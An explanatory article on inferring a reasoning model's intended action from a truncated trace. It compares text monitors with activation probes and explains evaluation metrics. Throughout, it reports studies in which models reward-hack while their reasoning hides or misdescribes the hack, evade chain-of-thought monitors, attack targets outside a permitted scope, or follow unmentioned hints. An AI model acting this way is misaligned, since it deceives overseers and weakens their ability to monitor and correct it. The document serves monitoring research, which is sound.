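# Judging what a model would have done from an unfinished reasoning trace

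## How reasoning gets cut off, and what "would have done" means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before it answers. A trace may run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands, and the model answers, or acts if it is operating tools, only after finishing it. Safety researchers read traces because a plan to deceive a user or sabotage a test can appear there before the model acts on it. But many traces are cut off because the model reaches a token or time limit, or because someone stops the run. The evaluator then has a partial trace and no action, and must judge what the model would have done and decide how the run should count towards the result.

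### One token at a time

The network inside such a model takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Ordinary software then draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely token (greedy decoding), while higher values give unlikely tokens a better chance.

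A model generates its reasoning trace and its answer in the same loop. It writes the reasoning inside a marked-off block until it produces a special token that closes the block, and whatever follows is the answer. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, write the query as *q*, the trace as a string of tokens *r*₁ to *r*ₜ, and the answer as *a*. The length *t* is not fixed beforehand. An agent, meaning a model that acts through tools such as a command line, repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result.

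Because a model samples each token, the same prompt can lead to different traces and different decisions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, asked a small open model, Qwen3-8B, whether to interview a job candidate, and ran each prompt 100 times. They selected eight prompts on which the answer varied. The model answered yes to these 46.3% of the time on average, so a single run of one of them is little more informative to an employer than a coin toss.

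### What stops a trace

The simplest reason a trace gets cut off is a cap on output. On Anthropic's Claude models, the cap covers the reasoning and the answer together, and Anthropic's *Adaptive thinking* warns that a model on a high effort setting is more likely to reach it. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, each response comes back with the label "max_tokens" if the cap ended it, and a different label if the text filled the model's whole context window. A response can also be cut off partway through a tool call, in which case the model had begun to act but there was no complete command to run.

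According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a response may come back with the status "incomplete" before the model has produced any visible text. A sample program in the documentation sets a cap of 300 tokens and prints "Ran out of tokens during reasoning" if no visible text comes back. OpenAI recommends that developers starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

With a thinking budget, the run still ends in an answer. The serving software counts the tokens inside the reasoning block and closes the block when the count reaches the budget. In the version described in PaddlePaddle's *Thinking budget*, the software forces a line break and then the closing token. Alibaba's Qwen team also inserts text in the model's voice. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), this text begins "Considering the limited time by the user, I have to give the solution", and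 the model then writes a final response from whatever reasoning it has. The ability to answer from partial reasoning emerged without explicit training, after the team had taught one model to answer both with and without reasoning.

Researchers often call the technique budget forcing, the name used in *s1* (2025). It can also extend reasoning instead of cutting it off. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes suppressing the closing token and appending the word "Wait" so that a model that was about to stop keeps reasoning.

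Some models need a cap on their reasoning to be usable. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) found that small thinking models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families never ended their reasoning on a non-trivial fraction of prompts, and that their benchmark scores fell close to zero without a cap. The report used a cap of 32,000 tokens, which it describes as generous but arbitrary. The choice of cap can greatly affect results. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark of teamwork between models, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 30.6% of episodes with a cap of 4,096 thinking tokens and in 59.7% with no cap.

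On commercial services, a reasoning "budget" has usually been approximate. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the budget on older Claude models a target rather than a strict cap, and Google Cloud's *Thinking* calls the one on Gemini 2.5 and earlier a soft limit. Newer models from both companies instead take a general effort or thinking level, and current Claude models reject requests that set a fixed budget. Evidence about reasoning that software cuts off at an exact token therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

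Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lets an evaluator limit an agent's clock time, working time, messages, tokens, model calls and cost. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains that a run that hits a limit exits early without an error, and that Inspect still scores it, "nearly always" as incorrect. If "correct" on a test means completing a harmful task, a run that hits a limit will therefore normally count as harmless. A run that crashes gets no score, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*.

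An evaluator may also stop a run on purpose, just before the agent takes an irreversible step. Many services also have a safety classifier, a separate program that screens for dangerous content and can end the response. Anthropic reports such a stop as a "refusal", with the policy category that triggered it, and OpenAI reports that its content filter interrupted the response. Anyone counting refusals needs to separate the ones the model wrote from the responses a classifier ended.

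Sometimes a model simply stops. Claude occasionally returns an empty response of two or three tokens, which Anthropic labels "end_turn", the same label as a normal finish. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) sorts the traces of open models into valid, empty, missing and truncated. Its "truncated" class includes both traces that hit the generation limit and traces that ended before their reasoning block closed, so the label alone does not show why a trace ended.

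An outside evaluator of a closed model may have no fragment to read. OpenAI does not return the reasoning text. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought; users can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but current models return an empty field by default. Resuming the trace where it broke off is also difficult. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reject requests in which the user has written the start of the model's reply. Wu and colleagues left closed models out of their main experiments because the services do not allow interruptions during reasoning. An evaluator can send a new message asking the model to carry on, but the model is then responding to a different text from the one it was writing.

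### A distribution, with no hidden fact behind it

When a run is cut off, a model that samples its tokens has a probability for each possible next token. Repeating this prediction token by token gives a probability for every possible continuation. The rest of the trace does not exist yet, unlike the ending of a film that someone switched off early.

"What the model would have done" is then a probability distribution over outcomes given the prefix, the part of the trace written so far. In symbols it is p(outcome | prefix). To get the probability of one outcome, take every continuation that ends in it and add up their probabilities:

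p(outcome | prefix) = Σ p(continuation | prefix), summed over all continuations that end in that outcome.

The prefix also includes the prompt and any tool results. There are too many possible continuations to list, so Macar and colleagues estimate the distribution by resampling. They run the model repeatedly from the same point and count how many runs end in each outcome. In their study of simulated blackmail, they used 100 runs per sentence.

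Suppose an agent's trace breaks off while it is weighing whether to delete a log that records its own mistake. An evaluator continues the run 100 times from that prefix, and the agent deletes the log in 30 of them. The evaluator should report a probability of deletion of about 0.3, with the sampling error for 100 runs, because it would be wrong to say either that the agent would have deleted the log or that it would not have.

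The difference grows when an evaluator adds up many runs. If 200 unfinished runs each had a 0.3 probability of ending in harm, about 60 would have done so. An evaluator who gives each run its more likely label would count no harmful runs, while one who labels a run harmful whenever it *could* have ended in harm would count all 200.

A model's random draws come from a generator that starts from a number called a seed, and with the same seed and the same setup the model writes the same tokens again. So there may be a fact about how a particular run would have continued. *ThinkJev* (2026) relies on this repeatability to work out what a model would have answered under several different budgets. If the evaluator has saved the seed and can reproduce the setup, replaying the run is a good way to find out how it would have continued. But a replay recovers only one draw. A model in use will meet similar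 situations under many seeds, and a safety evaluation is meant to estimate how often the model does harm across them. With greedy decoding, which Twist and colleagues used to remove sampling variation from their comparisons, the distribution shrinks to a single outcome, at least if the tools also behave the same way each time.

The distribution depends on the setup, so changing the temperature, the tools or how much more the model may write may change the share of harmful endings. The distribution also changes as the trace gets longer. Macar and colleagues measure the effect of a sentence in the hiring decisions as the probability of a yes just after the sentence minus the probability just before it. For instance, a remark that the candidate's last job was more senior pushed the model strongly towards no.

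### Four quantities that look alike

People who ask what an unfinished run shows may have any of four things in mind.

The *natural-finish distribution* is the one just defined, in which the model continues reasoning from the prefix until it produces the closing token itself.

The *forced answer* is the one the model gives if software closes its reasoning at the cut. Its distribution, p(outcome | prefix + closing text), may differ from the natural one. How the reasoning is closed can also matter. Wu and colleagues distinguish between closing the block, after which the model may still write a line or two of working, and also dictating the answer's format, which leaves no room for working. Asking the model to hurry up differs from both, because the reasoning stays open. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a test of models on images and video, compared an empty reasoning block with reasoning switched off.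 Neither setting involves any reasoning, but accuracy was 2.0 to 6.4 points lower with the empty block for Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma, whose thinking prompts contain an extra line or flag.

*ThinkJev* samples the model's answer at up to seven points in one trace, from zero tokens to the full thought, by closing a copy of the trace at each point while the original runs on. The resulting curve of forced answers shows what the model answers if stopped at a given point, such as 512 tokens. It is easily mistaken for a forecast of what the model would have done if left alone, which has to be measured separately.

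A *text monitor's guess* is a verdict or score from a person, a separate language model or a text classifier that reads the fragment. Its accuracy depends partly on faithfulness, the degree to which the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and collected 40 unfaithful traces, in which the model gave the hinted wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted longer and longer pieces of each trace under the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each piece. The longer the piece, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. So a trace can leave out the reason for an answer and still make that answer more likely, which means a monitor may need only a trace that predicts the answer, not a faithful one.

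A *probe's guess* is a prediction about the model's output based on its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes each token. The probe is a small classifier, and what it predicts depends on the labeled examples used to train it. If the labels came from forced answers, the probe has learned to predict forced answers, even if its name suggests something else.

In the example of the agent and its log, suppose the outcome is harmful in 30 of 100 runs when the model finishes naturally and in 55 of 100 when it is forced to answer, while the monitor gives a score of 0.8 and the probe 0.4. These numbers don't contradict each other. The two harm rates describe the same model under different treatments. The monitor and probe scores are estimates, and we can judge them only after deciding which treatment they should predict.

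### Scoring a guess

To test a monitor or probe, an evaluator collects prefixes, lets each run finish, and compares the predictions with the outcomes. Sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were harmful. F1 is 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity). The g-mean squared is sensitivity × specificity.

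Here are four imaginary monitors on 1,000 runs, of which 100 end in harm:

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged (of 100) | Harmless runs flagged (of 900) | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | G-mean squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 80 | 90 | 89.0% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Cautious | 50 | 9 | 94.1% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
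| Flags everything | 100 | 900 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is close to useless here, since a monitor that flags nothing scores higher on it than the eager monitor. The cautious monitor scores higher on F1 and the eager one on g-mean squared, so a paper's choice of metric can determine which method ranks higher. F1 also depends on how common harm is. If 500 of the 1,000 runs were harmful, and the eager monitor kept the same sensitivity and specificity, its F1 would rise from 0.59 to 0.84 while its g-mean squared stayed at 0.72. F1 scores from test sets with different rates of harm are therefore not comparable.

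Many monitors give each run a score, and the evaluator has to choose the threshold for a flag. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. If two harmful runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged, even if the new scores were badly wrong about how likely harm is.

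All these metrics compare a prediction with a single ending, so they can rate a perfect monitor poorly when traces are unfinished. If 1,000 prefixes each have a probability of harm of exactly 0.3, a perfect monitor gives each one a score of 0.3. About 300 runs will end in harm, and chance determines which ones. The monitor's AUROC is then 0.5, no better than guessing, and its g-mean squared is zero at any threshold. A low AUROC or g-mean squared can therefore mean that the monitor is poor or that the model's decision was still open at the cut. To tell these apart, an evaluator has to compare the prediction with the share of harmful endings over many continuations of the same prefix.

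## The view that reading the unfinished text is enough

The easiest way to judge an unfinished run is to read what the model wrote. If the trace breaks off while the model is planning to fake a test result, the reader predicts that it would have faked the result, and if it breaks off during honest work, the reader predicts more honest work. An evaluator with thousands of traces will probably have a second language model read them, with a prompt describing the behavior to look for.

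### Why the text should predict the action

A written plan is part of the input to whatever the model does next. The case for reading the text is stronger on hard tasks, because the network passes each token through a fixed number of layers and can do only a limited amount of work per token. When a task needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and build on them, and a monitor can read them too. Emmons and colleagues (2025) reported support for this, finding that models have more difficulty evading monitors when the task requires computation in the written reasoning, as summarized in *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

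Early practical evidence came from reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward in a way the designers did not intend, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that monitors detected more reward hacking by coding agents when they could read the agents' reasoning than when they saw only actions and outputs. In a July 2025 position paper, around forty researchers called the monitorability of reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety, according to TNW (2026). OpenAI has described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor".

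Even a model that needs its trace may write misleading things in it. In the grade-school mathematics experiments of *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models with swapped traces lost accuracy only on large problems, which fits the argument that models need the text for hard tasks. But a monitor could still see the wrong derivation in a trace that the model needed.

### Tests on finished traces

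*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025) presents a suite of tests for how reliably a monitor can infer something about a model's behavior from its trace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the suite and applies it to a new model. In an intervention test, the evaluator changes the prompt or the environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must determine whether the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the model solves a problem with few valid solutions, such as one that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, a grader checks the response for a property, such as whether the code games its tests, and the monitor must predict the grader's verdict.

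Outcome-property tests are the closest to judging an unfinished run, because the monitor has to predict what the response is like but doesn't have to explain what caused it. OpenAI also compares monitors given the reasoning, the actions, or both. When a run stops before the model acts, only the reasoning is available.

Across the suite, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions, and longer traces were generally easier to monitor. But GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was harder to monitor from its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most trace lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty, that leave out the evidence a monitor needs. On several tests, the gap largely disappeared when both models' traces were long and similar in length. The gap remained on a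 health test whose prompt included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale.

Training a model to be brief can also remove evidence. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter reasoning. Its average monitorability on a set of difficult science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48, on a scale of 0 to 4. Further training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

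Astra also weakens the argument from hard tasks, because it can do much more than earlier models without written reasoning. OpenAI cites UK AISI evaluations suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. A model has to write down its steps only when a task exceeds that limit.

In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied how much computation models did without writing it out. A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times, so more loops add computation without adding text. They gave small models questions along with a user's guess at the answer, and told the models to conceal the guess's role. When they raised the number of loops from four to eight, the monitorability score of Ouro-1.4B-Thinking fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8%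 to 23.6% on science questions. It fell less on engineering, and five other tasks showed no comparable drop. Looped models as a group were no less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra internal computation can therefore make a trace less informative, at least when a model is told to hide something, but the effect depends on the task.

Difficulty by itself also does not make a trace more revealing. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) followed two small models through training and found that monitorability was consistently lower on harder test questions. The best average g-mean squared was 0.64 for one model and 0.57 for the other. A sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 each would give a score of 0.64. But most of the tests used hints, and a model can follow a hint without writing it down, no matter how hard the question is. The result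 is therefore weak evidence about steps that the model does have to write.

### Hints that the trace does not mention

The best-known evidence against trusting traces comes from experiments with hints. Researchers ask a model the same question with and without a hint, see whether the answer changes, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that biased prompts could change a model's answers without the reasoning acknowledging the bias, and Chen and colleagues again reported unacknowledged hints in 2025. The reasons written in such a trace may be sensible, but they omit something that influenced the answer.

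More recent work measures how often a monitor can detect the influence anyway. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues told a model that a Stanford professor favored a particular answer. That answer was always correct, so a monitor could not find the influenced runs by looking for mistakes. They ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it. On questions like those used for tuning, monitors based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 0.77 on a version of g-mean squared, ahead of every probe. On questions about everyday physics, the monitor that had seen no examples fell to 0.46, while the best probe reached 0.67. The traces evidently contained signs of the hint's influence, but the monitor was worse at detecting them in a new subject.

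Scores from hint tests are also difficult to interpret, because some answers that match the hint would have matched it anyway. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 30% of runs without the hint (*p*₀) and in 60% with it (*p*₁). At least half of the matching answers in the hinted runs are then due to the hint:

R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ *p*₁ = (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 0.5.

Guan and colleagues take the share of matching answers that the monitor flags, divide it by R, the share that the hint caused, and cap the result at 1. If R is one half or less, a monitor that flags half of the matching answers scores 1. Fu and colleagues prove that this score is only an upper bound on the share of hint-caused answers that the monitor catches. The lower bound is (flagged share + R − 1) ÷ R, or zero if that is negative. It is zero in this example because the monitor may have flagged only answers that the hint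 did not cause. When Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to be more open about such cues, its score on one set of logic problems rose by 12.45 points under the upper bound and fell by 6.22 under the lower bound.

An evaluator with an unfinished run can often avoid this difficulty, because predicting the action matters more than identifying its cause. For example, a model might defer to the professor and then write a page of invented chemistry in favor of answer B. The page misrepresents why the model will choose B, but anyone who reads it can predict the choice. Similarly, the traces that Macar and colleagues pasted in made a hinted answer more likely without mentioning the hint.

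Anwar and colleagues make the distinction exact with conditional mutual information, written I(O; Z | X), which measures how much a trace Z reduces uncertainty about the output O for someone who already knows the prompt X. To estimate it, they compare the output's probability after its own trace with its average probability after other traces for the same prompt. If the output is equally likely after all of them, the trace doesn't help predict it. The measure can be high even if the trace leaves out the real cause of the output. But the probabilities come from the model itself, and an outside monitor may not be able to use all the information the model gets from its own text.

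Prediction can succeed when explanation fails, and vice versa. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, studied hints from an authority. A monitor correctly separated changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the network could not isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. In their study of software vulnerabilities, probes found relevant information in the model's activations, but a monitor with the reference answer did no better than always guessing the more common class.

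### When training changes what the model writes

Prediction fails when the reasoning suggests a different action from the one the model takes, and training can cause this mismatch. Anwar and colleagues trained a small model to pass the coding tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its reasoning. The model hacked 86.3% of the time, and the monitor caught 1.4% of the hacks. After further training to make the reasoning more informative about the output, the monitor caught 37.4% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of honest solutions. The hacking rate also fell to 26.6%, so the further training changed the model's behavior as well as its reasoning.

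Google saw a milder version of this when it analyzed a small training run, separate from any production model, to estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The frequency of words related to hacking fell by 61%, while features of solutions associated with hacking rose by 26%. The model left 11.2% of its reward hacks unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training pressure on the text caused the decline.

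If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number not mentioned in the reasoning grew from about 11 to 46, while the number discussed openly fell only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse. A careful monitor would still have had some evidence, since the reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of the hacks even at the end.

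The reasoning can also describe the opposite of what the model does. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports that penalizing a model during training for drifting from its earlier version led it to hack while its reasoning described actually solving the problem. A monitor that took such traces at face value would wrongly predict honest work.

### The sentence after the cut

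The monitorability tests above use finished traces. An unfinished trace may end before the sentence that reveals the model's plan.

The absence of a stated harmful intention is less reassuring in an unfinished trace than in a full one. Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs would end in harm, and the model states its intention somewhere in the full trace in 80 of those runs and in none of the harmless ones. A monitor that catches every statement leaves 920 full traces unflagged, and 20 of them (2.2%) come from harmful runs. Now suppose every trace is cut off halfway, before half of the statements appear. The monitor leaves 960 traces unflagged, and 60 of them (6.3%) come from runs that would have ended in harm. That share has almost tripled, even though the monitor still catches every statement in the text it reads.

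A trace cut off very early may contain nothing useful. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think give "Okay" a probability of more than 99% as the first token of their reasoning. A reader who sees only that token cannot tell a harmful run from a harmless one.

OpenAI found that longer reasoning traces are easier to monitor, but it compared finished traces of different lengths, so the finding doesn't show that a long fragment is enough. The first 5,000 tokens of a 10,000-token trace may contain less information about the decision than a complete 5,000-token trace.

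An unfinished trace can also mislead by showing good intentions. In simulated cybersecurity challenges that UK AISI ran on Astra, the model often attacked targets outside the permitted scope. In a subset of runs more likely to produce this behavior, the model considered the scope in its reasoning every time. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81%), but sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages. If the trace had stopped just after the model noted the rule or decided to ask, the model would have looked careful to a reader.

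Suspicious text can be equally misleading. On one set of coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor wrongly flagged some GPT-5.6 Sol traces even though they showed the model trying a hack and then reverting it. If those traces had ended before the reversal, even a perfect reader would have lacked the evidence that the flag was wrong.

How much the missing text matters depends on when the model settles on its action. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) suggests that many later steps come after the model has committed to an answer. If so, a forecaster would lose little by not seeing them.

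Anthropic treats reasoning transcripts cautiously when it investigates harmful behavior. It also looks at what the model appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, and how the behavior changed in nearby runs. Nearby runs are especially useful when a run is unfinished, because they may have reached the action that the unfinished run did not.

### Predicting the next step from a partial transcript

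Ivanova and colleagues tested monitors on partial transcripts. In 2026 they released nine tasks for comparing ways of analyzing reasoning, including three on predicting what a model will do next. Their text monitors were versions of GPT-5.2, with or without labeled examples, that either answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 100. They compared these monitors with three kinds of probe and a TF-IDF classifier, which gives more weight to words that are common in one trace and rare in others. They also checked whether each method still worked when its training or tuning material came from a different subject. Random guessing scores about 0.25 on g-mean squared.

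The first task was to predict, from part of a trace by Qwen3-32B, whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. This is hard to judge from the content, because the model often states an answer and then goes back to check it. On one problem about ice cream flavors, it checked its answer 13 times without changing it. Ivanova and colleagues cut the traces just before the model stated an answer, so that many prefixes would seem close to the end when they were not.

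The researchers labeled each prefix by continuing it 50 times. A prefix counted as "yes" if the token that closes the reasoning appeared between 20 and 60 tokens later in at least 45 continuations. It counted as "no" if that token appeared more than 200 tokens later, or not at all, in at least 45 continuations. They also balanced the two classes by length and by question, since longer prefixes tend to be nearer the end.

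The GPT-5.2 monitors predicted too often that the reasoning would end. The true rate was 50%, but the yes-or-no monitor with no examples predicted an ending for 97% of prefixes. The one with examples predicted an ending for every prefix, so its g-mean squared was zero. The monitors that gave scores did only a little better. When tuned on the same kind of puzzles as the test, they predicted an ending for 67% to 76% of prefixes, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.62. When tuned on a different subject, they predicted an ending for 93%.

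All three kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.90 even when trained on other subjects, and the word-frequency classifier also beat every GPT-5.2 monitor by a wide margin. Since that classifier uses only word frequencies, some of the signal was in the text and the language-model monitors failed to use it. Ivanova and colleagues tested one model at medium effort with a few prompts, and do not claim that every language-model monitor would fail. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

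The second task used a conversation with no hidden reasoning trace. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a puzzle and told it that it could type a command to delete itself if it got frustrated. The user kept replying that its answer was wrong. Gemma's messages became more and more self-critical, and after several turns it often typed the command. The methods had to predict from the conversation so far whether Gemma would type the command in its next reply.

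Here the labels came from 30 resamples of each conversation. A conversation counted as "yes" if Gemma typed the command in its next reply in at least 80% of them, and as "no" if it typed the command within two replies in at most 20%. Each "yes" had a matching "no" with the same number of turns and a last message of similar length. Linear probes and probes on sparse-autoencoder features (a way of splitting activations into simpler parts) had the highest g-mean squared, and the GPT-5.2 monitors were moderately above chance. The monitors that gave scores had about the same AUROC as the probes, which means they ranked the conversations by risk about as well. They had a lower g-mean squared because their threshold for a "yes" was in the wrong place. An evaluator could correct the threshold with labeled conversations from the same setting.

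Language-model monitors did best on the third task, though only by comparison. Qwen3-32B reasoned about a question, answered it, and then rated its confidence from 1 to 10 with reasoning switched off. The methods used only the reasoning to predict whether the rating would be higher or lower than usual for that question. In one example about confessing to a teacher, the model chose to confess after each of two traces, but its average confidence rating was 9.67 after one and 6.87 after the other.

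To find out which traces changed the rating, the researchers first ran 100 full exchanges per question. They picked the five traces whose ratings were furthest from the average, replayed each in 15 new conversations, and kept only those that shifted the ratings by a statistically significant and reasonably large amount. No method exceeded 0.48 on g-mean squared, even on the ethical dilemmas that supplied the training data. On mathematics puzzles, the probes and the word-frequency classifier fell almost to zero, while the GPT-5.2 monitors declined less but stayed near chance. Qwen cannot see its earlier reasoning when it rates its confidence, so a method has to infer the answer from the reasoning and then the rating from the answer.

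These tasks give limited support for relying on the text. Only the first of the three cuts a reasoning trace partway through, and the outcome to predict there is when the model stops reasoning, which is a different question from whether it does harm. A monitor that predicts the stopping point poorly may still detect a plan to delete a log.

The labels also make the first two tasks easier than a real evaluation in one respect. Ivanova and colleagues discarded prefixes with mixed outcomes, such as one from which the model stopped soon in 25 of 50 continuations, because a yes-or-no label for such a prefix would be close to arbitrary. This removed the prefixes that are hardest to judge and left those from which the model nearly always does the same thing. An evaluator cannot discard a run that hit a token limit while the outcome was still uncertain, and a high score on the testbed would not show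 that a monitor can recognize a run with a 50% chance of harm.

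## The view that the model's internal activations are the better guide

The text of a trace preserves only a small part of what the network computes while writing it. For every token, each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, produces 4,096 activations. If these contain information about the coming answer that the text lacks, a probe that reads them should predict the answer better than a text monitor. Probes did predict better than text monitors when Ivanova and colleagues tried to estimate how soon a trace would end. Most of the evidence about harmful behavior comes from requests that a model should refuse.

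### How to build a probe

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, used a simple recipe. They ran a model on many prompts and saved the activations of its last layer at the end of each sentence of reasoning. They then labeled each saved list of numbers with the outcome, safe or unsafe. A list of thousands of numbers invites overfitting when examples are few, so they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the examples vary most, to shrink each list to 50 numbers. Finally, they fitted a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

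p(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s), where s = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀ + *b*.

The *x*s are the 50 numbers. Fitting sets the weights *w* and the constant *b* so that examples labeled safe get high probabilities. It does not change the language model.

The probe's test set has to use prompts that were not in the training data. A 500-token trace has about 33 sentences, so it yields about 33 very similar examples. If some of them were in the training set and others in the test set, the probe could score well just by recognizing the prompt.

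### Predicting refusals

Chan and colleagues tested five open reasoning models, including s1.1 in sizes of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Developers had trained all five on reasoning data without further safety training, and the models often complied with harmful requests. Their reasoning could suggest either refusal or compliance. In one case, s1.1 wrote that a task was illegal and then gave the instructions anyway.

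The prompts came from StrongReject, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench, three collections of harmful requests. The researchers cut each trace after every sentence and had the model respond from each cut. The benchmark's automatic judge then labeled each response safe or unsafe.

They compared the probe with several text monitors, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, a small classifier called ModernBERT that they trained for the task, and the benchmarks' own harm classifiers, applied to the reasoning. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for s1.1-7B with 500-token traces. "Safe" is the positive class, so F1 measures how well a monitor picks out the minority of runs that end safely.

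| Monitor | StrongReject | SORRY-Bench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing at the base rate | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| ModernBERT | 43.6 | 31.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 52.1 | 50.9 | 55.0 |
| Harm classifier on the whole trace | 51.8 | 52.0 | 58.7 |
| Linear probe | 69.1 | 71.1 | 73.7 |

The probe also had the highest F1 on the other four models, though its lead was sometimes small. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B it scored 58.0, against 52.4 for the best harm classifier. That classifier had the larger area under the precision-recall curve (61.1 against 54.2), a measure that does not depend on a threshold. Part of the probe's F1 lead on this model therefore came from a better-placed threshold.

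Seven computer science graduate students also judged 60 traces. Their average F1 was 52 if they had first received 100 labeled examples and 57 if they had not. The students said that the reasoning rarely made the outcome clear, and that cues such as its length or the word "illegal" did not reliably predict it. A probe trained on the same 100 examples scored higher than both groups and GPT-4.1. With only 60 traces, the difference between the two groups means little, but the students' difficulty is consistent with the text classifiers' weak scores on the full dataset.

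### How much of the trace a probe needs

Chan and colleagues also ran an experiment more relevant to unfinished runs, in which they predicted a later response from an earlier point in the trace. They call the number of sentences already written the *prior* and the number still to come before the response the *foresight*. A probe that reads an 80-sentence trace at sentence 30 has a prior of 30 and a foresight of 50.

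With a prior of 30 to 40 sentences, F1 stayed around 50 to 60 even when the response was 50 sentences away. With a prior of five or fewer, it fell to 35 to 40 for distant responses. These probes were trained on the same combination of prior and foresight they were tested on. Surprisingly, probes trained only to predict the response immediately after the reasoning did better.

The researchers also measured how F1 changed with the proportion of the trace used. For s1.1-7B, it rose roughly in a straight line from about 50 with none of the reasoning to 75–80 with all of it. They estimate that reliable prediction takes about half the trace. F1 rose similarly for the larger s1.1 models but leveled off for the distilled R1 models.

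Chan and colleagues suggest that the model's stance may be largely settled early, with later sentences elaborating on it. But a score of 50 before any reasoning is well above random guessing, so the probe must get a good deal of information from the prompt alone. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) points out that some prompts are so unambiguous that the right decision is trivial. If a model nearly always refuses one request and nearly always complies with another, a probe can predict both responses, however far ahead they are, without detecting a decision in the trace.

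### Following the probe token by token

A single probe reading may come at an unrepresentative moment. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a probe at every token and studied the resulting curve, which they call a probe trajectory. They tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and used the WildGuard classifier to label the final responses as harmful or harmless.

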